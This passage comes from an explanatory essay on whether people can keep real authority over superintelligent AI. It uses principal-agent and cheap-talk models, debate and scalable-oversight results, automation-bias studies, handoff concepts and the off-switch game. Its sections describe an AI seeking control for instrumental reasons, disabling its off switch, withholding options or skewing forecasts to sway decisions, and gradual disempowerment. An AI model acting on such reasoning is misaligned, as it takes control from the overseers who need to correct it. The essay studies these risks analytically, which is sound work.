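The AI decides 94% of cases in each of the first three rows. When the share is 100%, this is harmless, because the council would have chosen the same projects if it had known what the AI knows. When the share is 10%, the council loses most of what it could have had. It still gets 14 with the AI and only 5 without it, so it is right to keep approving. Someone who saw only the council's votes couldn't tell which row the city was in.

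Under the division of labour, residents state their utilities and the AI is supposed to look for the project that scores best on them. If it does, the share is 100%, and residents still control what the city pursues, even though they approve plans they couldn't have found themselves. So supplying the facts lets an adviser get its own way only if it has aims of its own or residents have left theirs vague.

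A council can't easily find out which situation it is in. Raising its chance of being informed by one percentage point is worth 0.9 units if the AI's favourite project provides 10% of the best gain, but only 0.01 units if that project provides 100%. A council that trusts its AI will therefore sensibly stop studying projects, and if the trust is misplaced, it will have little chance of noticing.

Aghion and Tirole describe other things that shift real authority to subordinates, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions, and splitting supervision among several people. For example, company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it because they have no time left to investigate. A superintelligence could easily create both overload and urgency by proposing good projects faster than anyone could read them.

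A boss can also benefit from not overruling subordinates. People who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so a boss who knows less can sometimes end up better off. This is a weaker reason for a city not to overrule an AI, because an AI might be able to study projects with almost no effort.

More worryingly, the model implies that the more an AI knows, the closer its aims must be to the council's before it benefits from helping the council understand. Suppose the agent can share information that makes it easier for the principal to study the projects herself. The agent gains from sharing it only if the principal's favourite project would give it more than a fraction *e* of the most it could gain from any project, where *e* is the agent's chance of being informed. An official who is informed half the time would help the council only if the council's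 choice gave him more than half of what he wanted. An AI that is informed 99% of the time would help only if it got more than 99%.

The council can use its formal authority more actively if it can verify what the AI shows it. Aghion and Tirole give an example with three serious projects, one of which would harm the principal. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that its proposal isn't the harmful one. This protects her from the harmful project, though the agent still chooses between the other two.

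### How much can a biased adviser tell you?

A city might try to keep real authority by letting the AI report facts but not propose projects. Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an adviser whose aims differ from those of the person it advises will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the best height for a flood barrier is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres, and only the AI knows what it is. The residents want to build the barrier to exactly that height, but the AI wants it half a metre higher, and everyone knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the height built and the height it wants. The AI can say whatever it likes and nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk.

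If the residents believed every figure, the AI would say 4.5 metres when the best height was 4. They might subtract half a metre, but the AI would expect this and say 5, so they would have to subtract more. No exact figure can be credible. But the AI can credibly say "low", "medium" or "high" if everyone understands these words as follows.

| Message | Best height | What the city builds |
|---|---|---|
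| Low | 0 to 1.33 m | 0.67 m |
| Medium | 1.33 to 4.67 m | 3 m |
| High | 4.67 to 10 m | 7.33 m |

The city builds the midpoint of each range. If the best height is 1.33 metres, the AI would like 1.83, which is equally far from the midpoints of "low" (0.67) and "medium" (3). It therefore prefers to say "low" when the best height is below 1.33 and "medium" when it is slightly above. The AI doesn't gain by exaggerating, because the city would then build much more than it wants.

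Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the calculation behind such ranges. Let *b* be the bias as a fraction of the whole range, here 0.05. For the AI to have no reason to lie at a boundary, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With N ranges, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)*b*. They must leave some room for the first range, so N messages are possible only if:

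2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the AI can use at most three. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can use only one, which conveys nothing because the AI would send it whatever the truth was.

That is the best case for communication. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser's words mean nothing. If residents ignore whatever the AI says, it has no reason to make its messages informative, so they are right to ignore it.

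Some changes to the model allow more communication. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that a longer conversation produces better results than a single message for biases between about 0.13 and 0.35, so useful talk is sometimes possible even above 0.25. An adviser may also be credible on one question and not on another. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and only wants the customer to buy something. The customer can't trust him about whether either is worth buying, but can believe him about which is better. His advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. An AI that always wanted the city to build something could still give useful advice about which of two barriers was better.

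An adviser can become less credible when people have other information. Jain and Roy describe a factory manager who wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. In their main example, if headquarters publishes a demand study in full, she can make five useful distinctions about local conditions after weak-demand news, but none after strong-demand news. The best study is deliberately less precise, and lets her make four distinctions or two, depending on the result. They suggest that government forecasts affect spending agencies' advice in the same way. To keep its own decisions accurate, a government could use a detailed forecast privately and publish a vaguer one, but then the public would know less.

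All these models assume that the adviser chooses its words to serve its own aims. An AI that told the truth even when a lie would serve it better could say "4 metres". The limit on messages therefore shows how much a city would gain from an AI that was honest or, like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, had no aims.

### Is it better to let the adviser decide?

If a biased AI gives vague advice, residents may do better by letting it choose the height itself, because it will then use everything it knows, even though it will build half a metre too high. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal prefers delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with her uncertainty.

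The next table compares the options for the barrier. Each loss is the average squared error in metres. Residents who decide alone build it 5 metres high, the middle of the range. In the last column, the AI can choose any height up to a cap of 10 metres minus its bias.

| AI's bias | Most messages possible | Decide alone | Take advice | Let AI decide | Let AI decide, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
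| 0.1 m | 7 | 8.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 m | 3 | 8.33 | 1.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1 m | 2 | 8.33 | 3.08 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 m | 2 | 8.33 | 6.08 | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 3 m | 1 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 9.00 | 5.40 |

When the AI's bias is half a metre, residents who take its advice lose about six times as much as residents who let it decide. The division of labour leaves residents the final decision so that their own values will determine it, but an AI that knows they will adjust for its bias tells them less, and they end up further from what they wanted.

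Full delegation is worse than deciding alone once the bias passes about 2.9 metres. A cap helps most when the bias is large. If the AI recommends three metres too much and residents limit it to 7 metres, the barrier will still be too high whenever the best height is below 7 metres, but the average loss falls from 9 to 5.4. To set the cap, residents need to know roughly how biased the AI is, but they don't need to know the best height.

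Dessein found that keeping a veto over an agent's proposals usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict between them is extreme. An agent that fears a veto has a reason to choose proposals that will get past it, and these reveal less of what the agent knows. Residents instead set a cap beforehand and let the AI choose within it, so the AI gains nothing by trying to influence their reaction.

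Economists have found exceptions to Dessein's main result. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert decide what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves him, but one who has to persuade someone else may learn things that are useful to both, so advice can be better than delegation. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, advice can also be better if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister sometimes does better by keeping the decision and hearing a junior official's advice through a senior one with the opposite bias.

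Residents' biggest problem with a superintelligence might be that they don't know its bias. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the bias is half a metre and a 10% chance that the AI would build ten metres too high. The expected loss from letting it decide is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10.2, which is worse than deciding alone. If residents cap the barrier at 9.5 metres, the expected loss falls to about 3.1. A cap can therefore make delegation reasonable even when people are quite unsure of an AI's aims, at least when they can express the danger as a height or a sum of money.

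### How different can the AI's values be?

A city can give an AI some decisions and keep others. Herrmann and colleagues' work on total trust assumed that the expert shared the person's values, but they also studied AIs whose values differ from hers. They conclude that delegating *every* decision requires near-perfect alignment. To delegate that much, the person would have to agree with the AI's preferences between actions if she learned exactly what it believed and valued.

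The condition is this strict because delegating "every decision" includes the choice between any two actions that the AI and the residents rank differently. Suppose the AI agrees with residents about everything except a wetland, which it values at 10 and they value at 30. Most decisions about the city won't involve the wetland. But if draining it would save 20, the AI will drain it, and residents will lose a net 10 by their own values.

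Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment, because residents only need to gain on average over the decisions likely to arise. Suppose the AI makes 100 drainage decisions a year. In 95 of them, its better knowledge benefits residents by 5 units per decision, and in the other five, its view of wetlands harms them by 10 units per decision. They gain 475 units and lose 50, so they should delegate all 100 decisions unless they can identify the five harmful ones beforehand. People already accept this kind of trade-off when they hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. But if one of the five harmful decisions would harm residents by 1,000 units, they should keep making the decisions themselves.

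Herrmann and colleagues also consider AI's *reach*, meaning the decisions and options it has access to. In their example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, and each may open a box with an uncertain payoff or leave it shut. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three plus two better ones.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
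| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Neither would open box 3. If each is equally likely to face any of the boxes within reach, Alice can expect about 0.67 if she acts for herself and 1.9 if Bob acts for her. She would still gain if Bob kept up to about 1.2 for himself, so his greater reach can make up for a difference in aims. In an extreme case, Alice should delegate even to someone who wants to harm her, provided the option of his that is worst for her is still better for her than any she could choose herself.

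But reach can also make delegation more dangerous. An AI may be able to manipulate people in sophisticated ways or enter automated negotiations with very high stakes, which a person acting alone would not do. A superintelligence would probably have enormous reach, and could cure diseases that no doctor can treat or do damage beyond any doctor's ability. Residents would need to know which new options delegation would open up and how well the AI chooses among familiar ones.

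Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results. They think this works best for low-stakes, repeatable decisions. A city could test an AI on road repairs, but it couldn't learn by trial and error whether to let one redesign its government.

### Can people check answers they couldn't have found?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the council regains real authority by becoming informed more often. It can do this without finding the answers itself if it has a reliable way to check the AI's. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes one way to check, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a human decides which AI is right.

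Suppose an AI reports that a plan's 1,024 separate costs add up to £50 million, and a rival AI says the total is wrong. The judge asks the first AI for the subtotal of each half of the list, and the rival points to the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single item, perhaps the price of a pump, which the judge can look up. By checking one cost, she has found an error in a calculation she had no time to do herself.

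This works because a wrong total must contain a wrong part, and the rival has the ability and a reason to find it. Many arguments don't break down so neatly. A forecast of whether families will return to a flooded district might depend on hundreds of small judgements, none clearly wrong by itself. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), describe long arguments that contain a mistake neither debater can locate. The judge then can't treat the rival's failure to find a mistake as good evidence that there is none.

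Early experiments tested debate by hiding information from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used questions about long stories. Two AI debaters who could read the story argued for different answers, one of which was correct. The judge couldn't read the story but saw the debate, including quotations that a program had checked against the text.

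| Judge | Correct without the story or a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, presumably because the correct side had better evidence. By contrast, in the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, where nobody argued the other side, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

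The human judges in Khan's experiment could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. But people advised by a superintelligence might see all the evidence and still not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker AIs as the judges. Debate consistently beat having a single AI argue for one answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability.

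*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated the models on the Elo scale. In chess, a player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to win about 91% of the points. They then calculated how well people could oversee a system 400 points stronger through a chain of overseers, in which each trusted system helps check a slightly stronger one.

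| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about identifying liars | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberate flaws in computer code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best number of links in the chain, and the chances fell further for stronger systems. They come from particular games and from models much weaker than today's, so we can't use them to predict how often people would succeed in overseeing a superintelligence. But they give some reason to expect that oversight will get harder as the gap widens, by an amount that depends on the task.

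Even imperfect checking could return a lot of real authority to people. If debate raised the council's chance of being informed from 5% to 50%, the AI would decide about half of the cases instead of 94%. If the AI's preferred option gives the council only 10% of the best gain, the council's expected gain would rise from 14 to 55. If the council and the AI already had the same aims, it would hardly rise.

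For debate to have this effect, it must cover the options the AI didn't mention. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent chooses which of its findings to pass on. An AI that did the same could describe two of six possible projects, give accurate figures for both, and leave out the one the council would have liked best. A judge who checked every figure would find nothing wrong. The council could ask the rival AI to look for a better project as well as mistakes, but this would help only if the rival didn't also prefer to leave that project out.

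### Do people examine what they approve?

Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed principal uses what she knows. In practice, people often approve a machine's recommendation without examining it, even when it contains a mistake they could have found.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks had the right to change the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to Scrap Controversial Unemployment Scoring System* (2019), they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors.

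In the United States, the news organisation ProPublica reported a similar pattern in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). An algorithm at the health insurer Cigna flagged claims for rejection, and company doctors approved the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, in an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors had formal authority over those claims but almost no real authority.

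A low rate of changes doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If the Polish system had been right 99.5% of the time, even a perfectly careful clerk would have changed only one result in 200. Experiments provide better evidence because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

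| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An older experiment shows that people using a machine can miss things they would have noticed without it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a usually reliable computer aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Students followed the aid's recommendation about 65% of the time when the other instruments showed it was wrong.

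So a machine can gain real authority even over people who have all the information they need. A legal requirement for human approval is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't supervise algorithms as these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable.

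Supervising current AI agents also seems to be what people like least about using them. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and can edit files or contact other services with few pauses for review. They used a language model to judge whether each post described something the writer cared about as fulfilled or not, and sorted these concerns into six groups. Posts about supervising the agent were mostly negative in all six groups, while posts about what it delivered were mostly positive in five.

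People who post on Reddit may not be typical users, and the study didn't measure how often they approved actions without looking. But if supervision is unpleasant, people will probably do less of it, especially when the agent usually does good work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, becoming informed takes a lot of effort and the benefit seems small.

Telling people to reject more recommendations wouldn't help, because people who override a more accurate adviser usually make its answers worse. A city could instead include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many its officials catch, to estimate how often they would notice a real mistake. The city would need to be able to recognise enough mistakes to make the test. Airports do something similar when they occasionally add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that security staff inspect.

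It also matters which recommendations people examine. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a month, officials have time to study 50 properly, and the AI's aims conflict with residents' in 40. If officials can tell which recommendations involve a conflict, they can study all 40 and keep control of nearly everything that residents would have decided differently. If they can't, and choose 50 at random, they will examine only about two of the 40.

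## Could humans stay in charge of AI far more intelligent than they are?

City officials who have time to study only 50 of an AI's 1,000 monthly recommendations still have the right to reject all of them. In one sense they are in charge, but an outsider might say the AI runs the city. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to describe this difference in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft he posted for comment.

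### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In Kokotajlo's terms, people make a *trust handoff* when they put AI in a position to do them serious harm and rely on it not to. They make a *decision handoff* when AI in practice makes the important decisions, even if humans still approve them. A programmer makes a small trust handoff when he lets an AI write code that he can't check for hidden weaknesses, and a small decision handoff if he also accepts all its design suggestions except the obviously absurd ones.

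To explain a large decision handoff, Kokotajlo imagines a child king who lets his vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind rather than the king's. Similarly, the Merovingian kings of the Franks kept the crown for decades while their chief officials governed. In 751 one of those officials, Pepin the Short, took the crown for himself.

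The two handoffs can happen at different times. In *AI 2027*, people have handed over trust by about September 2027, when an AI that could probably seize power is designing its own successor. In the ending where AI stays obedient, people hand over decisions later. By July 2028, a superintelligence is making nearly all the major decisions and has negotiated a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee could reject the treaty but doesn't, because whenever it had objected before, the AI explained why the committee was wrong and the committee came to agree.

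People can trust an AI completely and still have good reason not to let it decide. Kokotajlo compares people in this position to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but might take the charity in a direction its members would hate. Herrmann and colleagues similarly find that delegating every decision to an agent with different values requires near-perfect alignment. Under the division of labour, the board could use such a candidate by relying on her honesty about the facts and making the decisions itself.

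A commenter on the draft doubted that this would keep much. The commenter suggested that a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings has made an "epistemic handoff", which looks a lot like a decision handoff. That would be true of the city if its AI skewed its forecasts. If residents build a barrier once the chance of flooding exceeds 10%, the AI can get the outcome it wants by reporting 11% or 9%. But if it always reports the chance it believes, its wishes don't affect the decision. So an epistemic handoff always requires trust, and it becomes a decision handoff when the AI chooses what to report in order to get its way.

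Another commenter thought the categories were too vague to test. The commenter argued that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board spends little time watching them, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had "handed off trust". If a trust handoff includes every arrangement in which AIs could win by acting together, the commenter continued, any automated economy will involve one, so predicting one can never be wrong. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and whether power is held by one AI or by many competing ones. Kokotajlo replied that the concepts were testable, though he wished they were easier to measure, and asked for better terms.

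The child king example suggests a way to measure decision handoffs. Researchers could collect cases in which officials and the AI disagreed at first, and count how often the final decision matched the AI's original view. A high count wouldn't necessarily be bad, because the officials might have learned something. Under the division of labour, the AI should win nearly all the disagreements about facts and hardly any about values. If it also won most of those about values, the officials would be in the king's position. Trust handoffs are harder to measure because they depend on what the AI could do, not on what it has done.

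### Why a capable AI might seek control

Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you survive, have plenty of resources and face nobody who can stop you. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the point about survival to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and gives Stuart Russell's version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An AI with the goal of keeping a river below four metres would do better if nobody could switch it off, and better still if it controlled the dams upstream, the electricity supply and the council's budget. It could seek that control without wanting power for its own sake. Because the same reasoning applies to proving theorems or curing diseases, some people expect any sufficiently capable system that pursues goals to seek control.

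On this view, people would be in danger once AI passed any of three thresholds: carrying out long-term plans better than humans can, replacing human thinking instead of adding to it, or improving itself without human help. Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds lie, so people might not realize AI had crossed one until afterwards.

The argument shows that control would be useful to an AI, not that every AI would try to get it. An AI that wanted to stay within limits set by people would defeat its own aim by seizing power. The argument also doesn't apply to Bengio's proposed Scientist AI if that system really has no goals. The argument is most convincing for an AI that tries to change the world in large ways and doesn't care how it does so. Adding a limit to such an AI's goals could help, but the limit would have to cover every route to control. For example, an AI that only wanted to avoid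 disabling its off switch might still persuade people never to press it.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seized it. People influence governments and markets explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their work and thought. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did all of this instead, the government would lose that reason.

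A city that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its residents healthy, skilled and willing to stay. If AI took over most jobs and that 80% came from taxes on data centres instead, losing many residents would hurt the city's budget much less than losing the data centres. When the two competed for water or electricity, residents would still have their votes, but the owners of the data centres could threaten to leave.

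Losses in one area could then cause losses in others. For example, AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws, while people got more of their news and ideas from AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, which might come first, people lose influence compared with AI while growing richer. In absolute disempowerment, which might follow, they become unable to secure even their basic needs. All of this could happen even if each AI obeyed the company or government department that owned it.

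This threatens the division of labour even if AI reports the facts honestly. Residents could keep the legal right to set the city's values long after its institutions had lost any strong reason to act on those values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a rough review of the paper, accepts a similar point about culture. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive or killed them tended to die out. That pressure disappears once the economy no longer needs human labour.

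In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out people's reactions. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that holds it back. In their account, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might strike, or elect a government that restricted it, years before it could do those jobs.

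Jedlička makes a good case that disempowerment isn't inevitable. But he doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe, and he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden upheaval. People would also have to resist while institutions still depended on them, since a strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that giving everyone an obedient AI to represent their interests and manage their assets would largely solve the problem, but suspects that Kulveit and colleagues would disagree. Such an AI could read every council paper and warn a resident that a new law would weaken her vote, but it couldn't restore the influence she had when the city needed her work.

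Perhaps she wouldn't need that influence. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but have considerable political power, because they own property and vote. That is evidence against the claim that institutions serve only the people they need. But most voters expect to be pensioners one day, and human police, judges and officials enforce pensioners' rights. Nobody knows whether votes and property would protect people as well if AI did those jobs.

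### The pressure to defer

Leaders who want to keep humans involved may find that they can't do so and stay competitive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that as AI improves, it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" to avoid deferring to it on more and more decisions. The organisation also says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that more time would be much better.

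Competition puts pressure on people to let AI decide. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One has people review every important decision and grows by 10% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 20%. After ten years the second company will be about 2.4 times as large as the first. The first company's customers and investors may leave long before then, even if its managers were right that the competitor was taking reckless risks. Armies face the same pressure, and the loser could suffer much more than a fall in profits.

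A rule that applied to everyone would remove the disadvantage. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures (reported in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But such a rule helps only if the participants can tell whether their rivals are following it.

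Kokotajlo thinks AI might make such agreements easier to enforce. Two countries that couldn't trust each other's leaders might both trust a suitably trained AI. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* similarly raises the possibility that AIs could be more trusted negotiators because others can inspect their "source code". One commenter replied that this no longer seems realistic, because developers create current AIs by training them, and nobody can yet read a trained AI's intentions by inspecting it.

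If people hand over decisions to AI, they may want them back later. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that this is likely enough to justify keeping their own decision-making institutions. Another commenter argued that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough, because people learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves. A council that only reviewed an AI's plans could sound competent for years after its members had lost the ability to make plans themselves. If the AI performed well, nothing would reveal the loss, and paying people to practise would look like a waste of money.

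Waiting too long to let AIs make decisions also has drawbacks. Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AIs too early but hand decisions over to them too late. There might then be a period when AIs could take over if they wanted to, but humans still insisted on approving decisions that the AIs would make better. He isn't confident about this, since people who trusted an AI's honesty but not its values would be right to keep making the decisions themselves.

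### Leaders with more intelligent staff

The best-known optimist about human control is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta's research laboratory and now chair of AMI Labs. Entrepreneur reports that he told an Nvidia conference that even with superintelligence "we're going to be their boss", and that he likes working with people smarter than himself. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* says he compared this to academia and politics, where leaders often have staff who know more than they do. By May 2026 he was telling people to prepare to manage agents instead of employees, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He thinks a sense of strategy and direction will matter more in that job than skill in handling people.

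The Decoder's *'Apex species'* summarises LeCun's view that people wrongly equate intelligence with a desire to dominate. He argues that even among humans, the most intelligent aren't usually in charge, and that AI would get its goals from people, so it could be far more intelligent than they are and still work for them.

LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't determine an AI's goals. People who expect AI to take over usually agree, and they worry because a very intelligent system that could have almost any goal might have a harmful one. An obedient superintelligence is possible for the same reason, but engineers would still have to build one.

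The comparison with human staff also depends on conditions that might not last. A minister who knows little about drainage can ask a second engineer, check a plan against common sense, or fire an official who misleads her. Her staff need their salaries and have different ambitions, so they are unlikely to unite against her. They are only somewhat more intelligent than she is, and only in some subjects. The child king, like the minister, is formally in charge of people more able than he is. LeCun expects people to be more like the minister, while Kokotajlo fears they will be more like the king.

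Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, is much more pessimistic. He has said he knows of hardly any cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, apart from a baby and its mother. A baby's cries make its mother get up at night because evolution gave her strong instincts to care for it. In 2025 he suggested that developers should try to give AI something like those instincts.

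That would protect people, but it wouldn't leave them in charge in LeCun's sense. A mother responds to her baby's crying, but she decides when it goes to bed and where the family lives. An AI that cared for people in this way would make the value judgements as well as the factual ones, taking their wishes into account as far as it thought was good for them.

LeCun and Hinton also differ about how much time people have. LeCun told Axios that new technologies have taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains, and he called the idea that AI will eliminate 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". If he is right, institutions will keep needing people for a long time, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe will be slow enough for people to notice and resist. Earlier technologies may be a poor guide, though, if AI can do much of the work needed to adopt it.

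### When would an AI let people switch it off?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a simple game to find out when an AI that aims to help people would accept their control. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0.

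Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and she knows which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot can prefer waiting without any respect for her authority, because it learns about what she wants from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always chooses correctly, a robot that aims to serve her interests never does worse by waiting, and does better if it is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad.

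People make mistakes, however. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, whichever kind of action it is. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q:

Value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q

This is more than 2 only if *q* is below 40%. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

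| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if her error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10q | below 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10q | below 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10q | below 0.1% |

With these payoffs, a robot that would otherwise act should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler has little idea how to judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would do more harm than good. A superintelligence that merely tried to maximise human benefit might reason about adults in the same way.

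The outcome also depends on the stakes. If a bad action would be worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 95% confident expects 4.5 from acting and 9.5 − 14.5q from waiting. It should wait for anyone whose error rate, q, is below about 34%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for waiting when the stakes are high. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

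The division of labour could help by reducing people's errors. A resident who judges a reservoir plan alone may often be wrong because she can't predict its effects. If an honest AI first tells her the consequences, she only has to judge whether she wants them. Her error rate might then fall from 40% to 5%. An AI that was 80% confident in its own judgement of the plan would have good reason to ask her at the lower error rate, but not at the higher one.

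But the AI will need her less as it learns what she values. If it can predict her answer with 99.9% accuracy, she may be more likely to press the wrong button by accident than the AI is to misjudge her wishes. In the game, her decision is also the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there are other sources, the AI might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

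Designers could try to keep the AI unsure of what people want by making it give too little weight to what it learns about them. This would make it more willing to accept correction but less useful, because it would often fail to recognise what people wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness increases when the AI has more actions to choose from, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

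### Obedience that doesn't depend on the calculation

Some designers therefore want AI to accept correction even when it is sure that people are wrong. Researchers call such an AI *corrigible*. Obedience can lead to worse results when the AI's confidence is justified. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, people misjudge 10% of actions, and the AI is 95% confident that an action is good. If the AI's confidence is justified, acting is worth 9 on average and waiting for people to decide is worth 8.5, so waiting loses 0.5. But if the true chance is only 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, so waiting gains 3. People should want the AI to wait if they think there is more than about a one in seven chance that it is this overconfident.

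The AI can't do this calculation for them, because an overconfident AI will probably also overestimate its own reliability. People who can't inspect an AI's reasoning have the most to gain if it obeys them whatever that reasoning concludes. They would lose some benefits by overruling the AI when it was right, much as a company loses some good deals by requiring two signatures on every large payment.

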